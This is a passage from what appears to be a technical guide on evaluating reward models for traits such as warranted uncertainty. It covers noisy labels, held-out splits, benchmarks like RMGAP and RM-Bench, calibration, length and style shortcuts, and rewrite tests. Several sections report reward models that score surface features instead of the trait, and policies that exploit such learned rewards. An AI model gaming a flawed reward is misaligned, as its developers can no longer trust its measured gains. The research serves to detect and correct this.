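with the angle in radians. For s = 1 this gives 65% if t is 0.5 and 58% if t is 0.25. A reward model with 92% accuracy on contrastive pairs could thus be only a little better than a coin on the pairs it will have to rank in use.

Labels are also less reliable for close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one response "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it "slightly better". If a human judge and a reward model both have noise of s = 1, they agree on about 86% of pairs at a gap of 2 and only 54% at a gap of 0.5.

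Researchers can have good reasons to leave out hard pairs, but doing so can raise accuracy considerably. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested only on "much better" choices because the "slightly better" ones were unstable, which left 291 of 821 usable judgments. An AI judge had already screened the pairs for large differences between the responses, so the 72.8% accuracy applies to fairly clear cases. *RMB*, by contrast, made its test harder by keeping only pairs whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 on a five-point scale. *TASTE* recommends reporting accuracy separately for pairs with different levels of human agreement, which takes little extra work.

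### What "held out" can mean

Test pairs described as "held out" may overlap heavily with the training data. If the pairs are split at random, one comparison of responses to a prompt can land in the training set and another comparison for the same prompt in the test set. The table lists five things a developer can keep out of training and use only in the test, with warranted uncertainty as the example trait.

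| New in the test | What high accuracy rules out | What could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Memorised labels | Knowledge of which answers suit the training prompts |
| Prompts | Reliance on those particular questions | Recognition of the generating model's stock phrases |
| Generating models | Reliance on one model's style | Cues that work in only one subject |
| Domains | Reliance on one subject's cues, such as "ask your doctor" | A general cue, such as "I'm not sure" |
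| Ways of expressing the trait | Reliance on a fixed set of phrases | A wrong idea of the trait in both sets of labels |

A test can use new domains but keep the old generating model, since the two choices are independent. New ways of expressing the trait take the most work. If the training responses express doubt mainly with "I'm not sure", the test could use responses that give a range, name the missing evidence or suggest where to check. Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2023, when it trained its trait model on free-form answers and tested it on yes/no questions.

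When people supply the labels, developers can also hold out some of those people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested only on participants whose judgments it had not used in training, and derived its scoring criteria separately for each split. Prolific got the same 66% when it held out voters, so that accuracy did not depend on memorising individual voters' tastes.

An average accuracy over many domains can hide failures in some of them. *RMB* covers 49 scenarios, with responses from 14 language models. In its scenarios about sexual content and sex-related crime, some reward models had over 70% accuracy and others did worse than guessing. Those models are now old, but the reason for reporting each domain separately still applies.

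### RMGAP and best-of-n accuracy

The *RMGAP* benchmark tests whether reward models adjust their judgments to the prompt. Each of its 1,097 instances has four responses to one request, differing in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model read all four and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that response the best choice. In one instance, a terse definition of armed robbery suits someone preparing legal documents, while a long, chatty explanation suits someone running a workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

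This design cancels out fixed preferences. Every response is right for its own prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that always scored the longer response higher would get each comparison right under one prompt and wrong under another. Its accuracy would be exactly 50% on pairs and 25% at picking the best of four. Higher accuracy requires matching the response to the prompt.

*RMGAP* tests 24 configurations, some of which use the same language model with different scoring methods. The table shows six, with figures in percent. Consistency is the share of prompts for which all three wordings produce the same order of the four responses.

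| Configuration | Pairwise | Best of 4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four responses | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging whether each response is good | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, grading each response from 1 to 10 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
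| DeepSeek-V3.2, grading each response from 1 to 10 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

The top two reward models on *RMGAP* are effectively tied, with pairwise accuracies 0.2 points apart. If its roughly 39,500 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be under half a point, which is still larger than that difference. But the comparisons come from only 1,097 instances, so the actual margin is probably wider.

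Best-of-four accuracy is much lower than pairwise accuracy, mostly because the right response has to outscore three others instead of one. The noise model above accounts for the right response having the same score in all three comparisons. Under that model, with equal trait gaps, 70% pairwise accuracy corresponds to about 47% best-of-four accuracy, close to the Skywork model's 49%. The best-of-four figure therefore adds little information about the Skywork model.

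Two models with similar pairwise accuracy can differ in how often they pick the best response from a list. On the harmlessness half of *RMB*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an earlier Skywork reward model both had pairwise accuracy of about 76%, but Claude picked the best response 52% of the time and the Skywork model 60%. That difference would matter to a developer who plans to use best-of-n selection.

Consistency can reveal a problem that accuracy misses. Qwen3-235B matched the Skywork model's pairwise accuracy, yet a change of wording altered its ranking for most prompts. The measure is strict, since it counts a swap between two wrong responses as a change. High consistency doesn't prove that a model is good either, because a model that always ranked by length would score 100%. Two DPO-trained models in *RMGAP* had consistency of 56–59% but pairwise accuracy of only about 55%, as one would expect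 from models that largely ignore the prompt.

Ties can also distort pairwise accuracy. *RMGAP* counts a comparison as correct only if the right response scores strictly higher, so ties count as errors, and whole-number grades often tie. Llama-3.1-8B, grading each response from 1 to 10, scored 30.0% on pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A grader that tied on 40% of pairs and guessed on the rest would also score 30%. If each tie earned half a point, that grader would score 50%.

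The 30% of comparisons that the best model got wrong are not all clear failures. Some labels may be wrong, because language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality checks. Some pairs are probably close. The Skywork model did worst on reasoning tasks, at 65.9%, and *RMGAP* suggests that mathematical derivations and code explanations leave less room for differences in style, which means smaller trait gaps in the noise model.

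### Calibration and rank correlation

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the score gap, so it matters whether a reward model makes its mistakes at small gaps or large ones. Calibration measures this. The Bradley-Terry formula turns every gap into a predicted probability, and a developer can take all the pairs with a prediction of about 90% and see whether the labels agree about 90% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses a standard summary of the discrepancies called expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins and computes

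ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |average predicted probability − observed frequency|.

If a model gives one response a 90% chance of being the better one on half the pairs but is right on only 70% of those, and is well calibrated on the rest, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. A model that always gives both responses the same score predicts 50% for every pair, and its ECE is zero if the test counts each pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does. Calibration is therefore only useful alongside accuracy.

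*RewardUQ* also counts confident mistakes. Its models give each response a range of plausible scores, and a prediction is confident if the two responses' ranges don't overlap. The share of predictions that are both confident and wrong is a useful warning before training on the scores.

Large score gaps seem more trustworthy than small ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested reward models on six preference datasets and found that very certain predictions closely matched the labels, even though average accuracy varied. But calibration compares predictions with labels, so a reward model that had learned the labels' bias toward confident answers could be perfectly calibrated and still misjudge the trait.

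If raters have graded several responses to one prompt, a developer can also compare the reward model's full ranking with theirs. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one (80% accuracy gives a tau of 0.6), so it adds no information. Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, penalises a response more heavily the further it is from the rank the raters gave it. Developers should calculate either measure separately for each prompt, because scores for different prompts are not comparable.

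*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured the Spearman correlation between model scores and human preference ratings. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the correlation was 0.246 over 500 items and 0.108 after the researchers dropped roughly the third of items on which people agreed most. Some of that drop would happen with any model, because average ratings on disputed items tend to cluster near the middle, which leaves little variation to correlate with. But even 0.246 is low, and a developer who tested only on clear-cut pairs might not have discovered how weak the correlation was.

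## How surface features raise accuracy without the trait

A reward model can do well on held-out pairs with perfect labels and still have learned little about the trait. Learning any property that separates winners from losers can lower the training loss. If the trait is humility, the humble answers may also be longer, contain fewer bullet points, or come from a different language model than the arrogant ones. Properties like these, which correlate with the trait in the data but aren't the trait, are surface features. If the developer makes the training and held-out pairs in the same way, a surface feature predicts the labels equally well in both, so relying on it raises the measured accuracy.

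### A worked example with length

Suppose a developer wants a reward model for warranted uncertainty, and the response with more of the trait is also the longer one in 80% of the pairs, because caveats add length. A rule that always picks the longer response would be 80% accurate. The remaining 20% are conflict pairs, in which the response with more of the trait is shorter.

A reward model that ranks 98% of the agreeing pairs correctly, but only 30% of the conflict pairs, has an accuracy of

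0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 30% = 84.4%.

The model's overall accuracy is 84.4%, but it does worse than chance on pairs where length and the trait disagree. A model that got 84.4% right both on these pairs and on pairs where length and the trait agree would have the same overall accuracy. That overall accuracy is compatible with anything from 22% to 100% on the pairs where they disagree.

The difference matters when the pairs come from another source, such as the policy's own responses. If the more candid response in those pairs is the longer one only half the time, the model that relies on length gets (98% + 30%) / 2 = 64% of them right, while the other model still gets 84.4%.

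A model can end up like this by minimizing the training loss. Suppose a model can see only length and scores the longer response higher by w. Raising w lowers the loss on agreeing pairs and raises it on conflict pairs. The two effects balance when the model gives the longer response an 80% chance of winning, at w = 1.39. The average loss has then fallen from 0.693 to 0.500, even though the model has no information about the trait.

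Suppose the model also learns to detect the trait, but its estimate favours the right response in only 70% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length. The loss is lowest when this estimate adds 0.85 to the score of the response it favours. Since 0.85 is less than 1.39, length still determines which response scores higher in every pair. Accuracy stays at 80%, and the model gets every conflict pair wrong even though it has some information about the trait. If the estimate were right in 90% of pairs, it would add 2.20 and outweigh length in every pair, so accuracy would be 90% on both kinds of pair. In practice a trait is clearer in some responses than in others, so a model can fall between these extremes, as the one with 30% accuracy on conflict pairs does.

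Whether a reward model uses the trait or the surface feature depends on which it can detect more reliably. Length is easy to detect, but Kundu and colleagues found that detecting several of their traits took a model with 175 billion parameters. The model may also learn the feature first, since neural networks trained in the usual way tend to learn simple patterns first. If the feature accompanies the trait in every pair, a model that has learned the feature has almost no loss left to reduce, so training puts almost no pressure on it to learn the trait.

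The worse of two models can even have the higher accuracy. Suppose the score gap is the sum of a part that reflects the trait, a bonus for the longer response, and normally distributed noise. Accuracies of 98% on pairs where length and the trait agree and 30% on pairs where they conflict then imply a length bonus about 1.7 times as large as the trait part. Without the bonus, the same model would get about 78% of both kinds of pair right. Its accuracy on conflict pairs would more than double, but its held-out accuracy would fall from 84.4% to 78%, so a developer comparing held-out accuracies might keep the original.

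Several weak features together can also raise accuracy as much as one strong feature. If five independent features each go with the trait in 70% of pairs, picking the response that has most of them gives 84% accuracy. A developer who tested the features one at a time would find that none came close to explaining the reward model's accuracy.

Tien, He and colleagues showed the problem experimentally in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). They used simulated control tasks, where researchers know the true reward and can generate preferences from it. The learned rewards made very few errors on test comparisons, but policies trained on them did badly by the true reward. Training led the policies into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. Adding irrelevant features to the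 reward model's input made this worse, as did noise in the preferences. Simulated robots are very different from chatbots, but the experiment had a true reward to check against, which work on humility lacks.

### How the making of pairs plants the difference

Developers often introduce surface features themselves when they make contrastive pairs. *Open Character Training* trains small chat models to take on eleven characters, including a "remorseful" assistant that apologises constantly and plays down its abilities. The teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the preferred responses from instructions that describe the character. The student model (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) writes the rejected responses before its training, answering the same prompts without those instructions.

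Character is only one of several differences between the chosen and rejected answers. GLM, the teacher, is a different model from the student, with its own typical phrases, formatting and length. It also reasons before it answers, and the researchers begin that reasoning with a sentence about expressing its character traits. They remove the reasoning from the training data, but it has already shaped the answer. The teacher's instructions also forbid disclaimers and comments about its own character. The student has no such instruction, so stock disclaimers are probably more common in the rejected answers.

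This is not necessarily a flaw in the original project, which uses DPO and so has no separate reward model. It may be acceptable there for the student to pick up some of the teacher's style along with the character. But a reward model trained on the same pairs could get close to 100% held-out accuracy by learning only to recognise GLM's writing. Because GLM wrote every winner and no losers, there would be no conflict pairs to reveal the problem. Recognising GLM's writing would not help the reward model when it later had to rank several responses from a single policy.

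Results on ability tests hint that the training passed on more than character. The project found little change in ability apart from lower scores for a deliberately malicious character, whose preferred responses often contained subtle errors. However, Qwen's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose from 59.5% to about 70% for two kindly characters and to 67.2% for the malicious one. A trait shared by all three seems unlikely to explain these gains. Something else in the training may be responsible, but not necessarily the pairs, because the students also trained on text they had written about themselves.

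In principle, the teacher's style is fairly easy to control for. A developer could have the teacher write both responses in each pair, one as the remorseful character and the other as a different character. Signs of GLM would then appear in both responses, so they would not predict which one is preferred.

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs with roughly this symmetry. They trained models towards either "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (personal values and consideration of other people), two opposite preferences in the Myers-Briggs personality scheme. Each of their 12,159 pairs has a Thinking answer and a Feeling answer to the same instruction, both from one existing dataset. They marked the Feeling answer as the winner to train a Feeling model, and swapped the labels to train a Thinking model.

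Here both sides were written to express a preference, so the winner doesn't stand out merely for having a personality. The swap also helps because if the Thinking and Feeling models both change in the same direction from the original, the cause is probably something in the training unrelated to the preference.

However, symmetry doesn't remove features that are more common on one side. If Feeling answers tend to be longer, or often begin with "I understand", a reward model can still use that, and swapping the labels only changes whether the feature raises or lowers the reward. Liu and colleagues also trained on all the pairs. That is reasonable because they tested the trained models on other tasks, but it means there is no held-out pairwise accuracy to compare with that of a simple rule, such as one based on length.

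Kundu and colleagues generated both responses with the same model and gave it no instructions about the trait, so the responses did not come from different sources. Surface features can then raise accuracy only through the labels or because they naturally accompany the trait.

### Surface features in a benchmark

Surface features also turn up in pairs that researchers assembled with some care. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for them automatically in RewardBench 2, a widely used test set for reward models. They showed a language model unlabeled examples and asked it to write surface patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false. They ran the code on all the responses and kept the patterns that were significantly associated with winning or losing in one part of the data and again in another.

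The table shows one pattern from each of five subsets. The "without" column follows from the odds ratios and precision figures that Ravuru and Srivastava report.

| Subset | Pattern in the response | Outcome | With the pattern | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | about 42% |
| Safety | An apology | Preferred | 89% | about 24% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 86% | about 21% |
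| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Preferred | 47% | about 24% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 84% | about 72% |

The right comparison is between the last two columns, because RewardBench 2 mostly groups one good response with three bad ones, so a randomly chosen response is usually a rejected one. By that comparison, the apology is a very strong cue and the length pattern in the Ties subset is a weak one.

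The search found 195 patterns in Ties and 163 in Focus, but only four in Math and three in Factuality. In the subset about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed. That subset may still have surface cues, because the method can find only patterns that fit in a line of code and would miss, say, a condescending tone.

The same surface feature can raise accuracy on one set of pairs and lower it on another. Ravuru and Srivastava say their search recovers known biases of reward models, including a link between length and reward. Reward models are known for scoring long responses too highly, but long responses in Focus and Ties tend to be the rejected ones. A reward model that favoured length would lose accuracy there, while one that penalised length would gain accuracy regardless of the answers' content.

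They didn't test any reward models on these patterns, so the results show which shortcuts are available but not which ones reward models use. The distinction matters because a model may not use every available shortcut. In the same paper, they trained two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten surface patterns that predicted the answers, edited examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer, and measured how much the classifiers' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. One of the strongest patterns, with an odds ratio of 10, had no clear effect on either classifier, though that test used only 27 edited examples and could have missed a small effect.

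The same classifiers are a real case of the effect in the worked example. In ordinary data, a sentence that shares many words with another often follows from it, and BERT's accuracy on that data was roughly 84%. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap. On three groups of pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first, BERT was right 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% of the time. RoBERTa, which has the same general design but better pretraining, was right 80.5%, 30.2% and 40.7% of the time. So the weakness depends on the model as well as the data, and its size could not be judged well from ordinary test accuracy. RM-Bench applies a similar idea to reward models.

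### Surface features in reward models' scores

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer responses. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the full procedure's improvement over the starting model. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which easily picked up length biases in the preference data.

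In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined 19 features at once, using Anthropic's public collection of 160,800 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and two small reward models from OpenAssistant. One model had been trained only on other preference data, and the other on Anthropic's comparisons as well. GPT-4 Turbo tagged every response for each feature. The researchers called helpfulness and harmlessness "target" features and the other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, "spoiler" features.

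They then estimated how much each feature adds to a response's score when the prompt and the other features stay the same. Before training on Anthropic's data, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points. After training, it raised the score by 2.09 points, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The amount eloquence added fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

Training on harmlessness labels made the scores depend much more on harmlessness and less on eloquence. But eloquence was still associated with higher scores, and comparing tags with scores can't show whether eloquence itself raised them or something that goes with it.

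The later model agreed with the human labels on 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the earlier one. It had trained on these pairs, so its held-out accuracy may well have been lower. GPT-4 Turbo's tags for helpfulness and harmlessness did not favour either response on 73% of the pairs, so they leave much of the model's accuracy unexplained. Any success on those pairs must come from differences too fine for a yes-or-no tag, or from other features.

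Some of the disagreements may come from labelling errors. Where the tags favoured one response, they matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of the pairs that both ranked wrongly. Revel and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model apply a similar standard of helpfulness and harmlessness, which sometimes differs from the labellers'. The labels could be wrong in those cases, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could both be influenced by the same surface features, such as confident and polished prose. Their agreement doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

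To test the effect of tone more directly, the researchers had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style with the same meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell by three points, to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a clear effect. The odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred response became less positive, and by a similar amount when the rejected response became more positive.

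That effect is small, and the margin of error on the 71% is also at least two points, because there were at most about 1,600 rewritten pairs. The reward model somewhat favored cheerful text, but tone did not produce most of its accuracy. The result covers only the features that the rewriting changed, so it doesn't show whether length affected accuracy.

### What the base model brings

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model and can get unwanted features from it, as well as from preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models keep some of the original model's leanings. They studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, the open model families of Meta and Google. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each reward model score every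 word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer.

One study used word lists from psychology to compare agency words, which concern individual goals (like "success" and "ability"), with communion words, which concern relationships (like "love" and "family"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. Among their ten top-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

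A reward model might give high scores to words it has seen often, whatever the question. To check for this, the researchers also asked about the worst thing ever, and the difference between the families reversed, as it should if the scores reflect what the words mean as answers. For moral words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, however, the difference went the same way for the best thing and the worst thing, so it may reflect little more than how the models score those words regardless of the question.

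The ten models had different developers and training data, so the researchers also trained their own from one Llama model and one Gemma model, using identical preference pairs and settings. The gap between the two was widest early in training. With about 77,000 pairs, it narrowed until about a third of the way through training and then stopped narrowing. In other runs, training on roughly 100,000 pairs or more removed most of it. But reward models built on Qwen, a family from Alibaba, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two public models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also still differed from each other after training on more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method may preserve more of the base model.

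An inherited leaning like this can survive training without raising accuracy, because the training pairs contain little evidence about it either way. Held-out pairs from the same source will contain just as little, so two reward models can have almost the same accuracy and rank new responses differently. Suppose a developer trains two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, to penalise stated desires for power, using only pairs in which one response is blatantly power-seeking. Both models might get nearly every held-out pair right. But if they then score a response about friendship and a response about ambition and achievement that expresses no desire for control over others, the Llama-based model might well give the second a higher score relative to the first than the Gemma-based model would.

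This example goes beyond what Christian and colleagues tested, since their answers were single words. They note that earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers several words long. It is still unclear whether the leaning makes much difference to whole paragraphs. A developer can get some evidence with little effort by training reward models from two base models and looking at the pairs where they disagree.

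### When the feature is part of the trait

Calling a feature spurious assumes it isn't part of the trait, but sometimes it partly is. A thorough answer to a complicated question has to be fairly long. A harmless answer to a request for bomb-making instructions has to decline. An uncertain answer needs words that express uncertainty. A reward model for thoroughness whose scores rise with length may therefore be working as intended. Debiasing methods that remove all the influence of length would also remove some thoroughness.

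Measuring more features doesn't settle which ones are part of the trait. In the study of Anthropic's comparisons, the 17 spoiler features include refusing a request and violating someone's privacy. Yet refusing is often the harmless thing to do, and protecting privacy looks like part of harmlessness under most definitions. The bonus of 2.09 for harmlessness therefore leaves out whatever harmlessness contributes through refusals and privacy. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way of defining spoilers. The apologies in RewardBench 2 raise the same issue. Refusing is part of the right answer to many prompts in the Safety subset, and saying sorry is a common way to refuse, but a blunt "No, I won't help with that" should do just as well.

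Ravuru and Srivastava tested a surface feature closely tied to the trait. In film reviews, words like "superb" and "terrible" strongly predict whether the review is positive or negative, with an average odds ratio of about 5, which makes them look like shortcuts statistically. When the researchers removed these words but kept the overall opinion the same, BERT's predictions moved by less than one percentage point on average, and none of the 13 patterns they tested had a significant effect. BERT apparently relied on the opinion expressed by the whole text, to which those words normally contribute.

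Tests like this require a definition of the trait, so that someone can judge whether the edited text still has the same amount of it. That is easy for a film review and harder for personality. On a task about interpreting indirect replies to yes-or-no questions, Liu and colleagues found that their smallest Llama model labelled 23.9% of the replies unclear before training, 2.7% after Thinking training and 72.4% after Feeling training. If Feeling means attention to values and to other people, the higher share after Feeling training looks like a side effect of how the Feeling answers were written. If it includes care about reading things into what others say, the higher share is part of the trait. We can't tell from the training pairs which definition the developer had in mind.

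A useful definition of the trait lets a judge change a surface feature without changing the trait. Suppose a thorough answer is one that covers what the reader needs to know. Repeating a paragraph then makes an answer longer but no more thorough, so the reward model's score should stay the same. Cutting an essential step makes the answer shorter and less thorough, so the score should fall. If the developer only wrote "detailed and comprehensive" in the labelling instructions, two judges could reasonably disagree about the repeated paragraph.

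The objection is stronger against a correlation between score and length, which the trait itself may produce, than against errors on conflict pairs. If the labels follow the developer's definition, the shorter answer in a conflict pair for thoroughness covers more of what the reader needs. A reward model that ranks only 30% of those pairs correctly therefore usually scores the padded answer higher.

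## Tests that tell the trait from its surface features

A reward model that scores padded answers higher can still pass an ordinary held-out test, so a developer needs tests that separate the trait from the features that accompany it. The simplest take a few lines of code, and the most demanding require access to the reward model's internal activations.

### How well the cues do alone

The easiest test is to score the held-out pairs with a rule that always picks the longer response, or the shorter one if that works better on the training pairs. If the rule gets 80% right and the reward model gets 82%, the 82% is weak evidence that the model has learned the trait. A simple classifier that learns a weight for each word is a stronger baseline, because it can add up many weak cues. Another baseline is a copy of the reward model trained on the same responses without their prompts.

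*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the maths pairs of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, every preferred solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every rejected one puts it under the heading "# Answer". A rule that looks only for the box would therefore pick the preferred solution every time without checking the maths.

For admitting uncertainty, the obvious surface features are hedges. If a classifier given only phrases like "I'm not sure" and "I think" matches the reward model's accuracy, the reward model may only be counting hedges. Accuracy without the prompt is harder to interpret, because some responses reveal the question. Whether "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912" is warranted depends on the question, so a model should do poorly on such responses without the prompt. "The capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" repeats the question,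 so a model that has learned some geography can still detect the overconfidence. For a stated desire for power, the response usually contains all the evidence, so high accuracy without the prompt is no cause for concern.

A strong baseline shows that a shortcut was available, though the reward model may not have used it. The model may also have learned a shortcut whose baseline is weak, because a cue found in few pairs barely changes overall accuracy. A reader's comment on Riggs's *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of a preference model trained on Anthropic's public comparisons, includes counts of two such cues in that data. The string "https://" appears only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. A rule against web addresses is therefore right in 83% of the pairs it applies to. Those pairs are under 1% of the data, so if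 the rule guessed on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 50.2%. "I don't know" appears only in the rejected response in 230 pairs and only in the preferred one in 165, so a rule against it would affect overall accuracy even less. The preference model still gave lower scores to responses containing either string. For a rare cue, the developer should therefore calculate the rule's accuracy on the pairs that contain it.

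### Matched and conflict pairs

A more direct test varies the trait and the surface feature separately. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this with correctness or safety as the trait, and length and formatting as the surface features. GPT-4o wrote most of both the good and the bad answers, so a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. For the chat questions, the concise versions average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the detailed plain-text versions average 350 to 400.

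Pairing each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy is measured on the comparisons in which both answers have the same style, "easy" accuracy on those in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy on those in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The hard comparisons are therefore conflict pairs. A rule that always picked the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones.

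The table combines results from 2024 with later ones from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026). All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
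| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Skywork's original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

The first model had the best average in 2024, yet it did slightly worse than guessing on hard pairs. If we again assume that the score gap is the sum of a part for correctness, a bonus for the more elaborate style, and normally distributed noise, this model's accuracy on easy and hard pairs implies a style bonus about 1.15 times as large as the correctness part. For the best model in the table, which was trained on 40 million preference pairs, the ratio is about 0.13. The problem is therefore not inherent in reward models, but it persists. The Gemma model that *Patterning in Practice* trained on Skywork's original data as a starting point for its experiments got only 42.4% of hard pairs right.

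Accuracy on hard pairs can mislead when reported alone. SOLAR had the highest hard-pair accuracy of the twenty leading models in 2024, but it did worse on easy pairs than on hard ones, which suggests that it favoured concise answers. A rule that always picked the plainer style would score 100% on hard pairs. A reward model passes only if its accuracy is high on both easy and hard pairs.

Fein and colleagues found the same reversal in newer reward models. They took school maths problems, each with a right solution and a wrong one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), and had a language model expand the right solution to an average of 477 words. The old OpenAssistant model was no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually preferred the expanded right solution to the wrong one. Several newer models were less accurate with the expanded solutions. Their developers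 had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

A low score on hard pairs may come partly from how the pairs were built. The concise answers in *RM-Bench* are summaries, and a 40-token summary leaves out details that a reader may want. The labels are right if only correctness matters, but a reward model trained on overall preference may have learned to give higher scores to answers that include those details.

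To test for admitting uncertainty, a developer would need to vary both length and hedging. On the Vanuatu question, a conflict pair for length could set "I think it's Luganville, but check" against a confident paragraph about Luganville's history as the capital. Pairs with correct answers would serve as conflict pairs for hedging, because the direct response should win. If half the questions have wrong answers and half have correct ones, and the longer response should win in half of each group, neither length nor hedging alone can raise accuracy above 50%. However, the developer can only test features they think of, so a model that relied on a sympathetic tone could still pass.

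### Rewriting one property at a time

Matched pairs show whether a feature changes the ranking, while rewrites can show how much it changes the score. Ideally, the developer would compare two responses that differ only in the property of interest. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the property's effect as the average difference in score across such pairs. Comparing the average scores of hedged and direct responses in a dataset doesn't measure this effect, because the hedged ones may also be longer or answer harder questions.

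A developer can get closely matched pairs of answers by asking a language model to add doubt to an answer and change nothing else, but the model changes other things anyway. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by testing whether starting with a vowel affects a film review's score, which it should not. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6, and GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, so the two-point difference may not be due to the first letter.

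They fixed this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o rewrote its own rewrite to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. The method compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so both sides of the comparison have corrected spelling. For a response that starts out without the property, the estimate is

effect = score(rewrite with the property) − score(that rewrite, rewritten without it).

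If a response has the property, the developer rewrites it to remove the property, rewrites the result to restore it, and compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites. The estimate is the average difference over many responses. When Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, but the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

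A rewriter's general style can also affect the score, though it is less visible than side effects such as typos. For each of five reward models, Fein and colleagues correlated the scores of responses with how typical they were of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Comparing rewrites with other rewrites should cancel much of this effect.

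Comparing two rewrites corrects for the rewriter's side effects if those effects are the same in both directions and add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the property. Hedging can easily break the first condition, because adding doubt makes a response longer and removing it makes the response shorter. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for doubt, 0.5 for the extra words and 2 for the polish GPT-4o adds to every rewrite. Comparing a direct original with its hedged rewrite gives an effect of 3.5. Comparing two rewrites cancels the polish but not the extra words, so it gives 1.5 instead of 1. The developer should therefore check the lengths of the two rewrites, or ask the rewriter to make them equal.

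When the trait is warranted uncertainty, the developer also needs to estimate the effect of doubt on the score separately for right and wrong answers. Doubt should raise the score of a wrong answer and lower the score of a right one, so the average effect could be near zero both for a perfect reward model and for one that ignored doubt.

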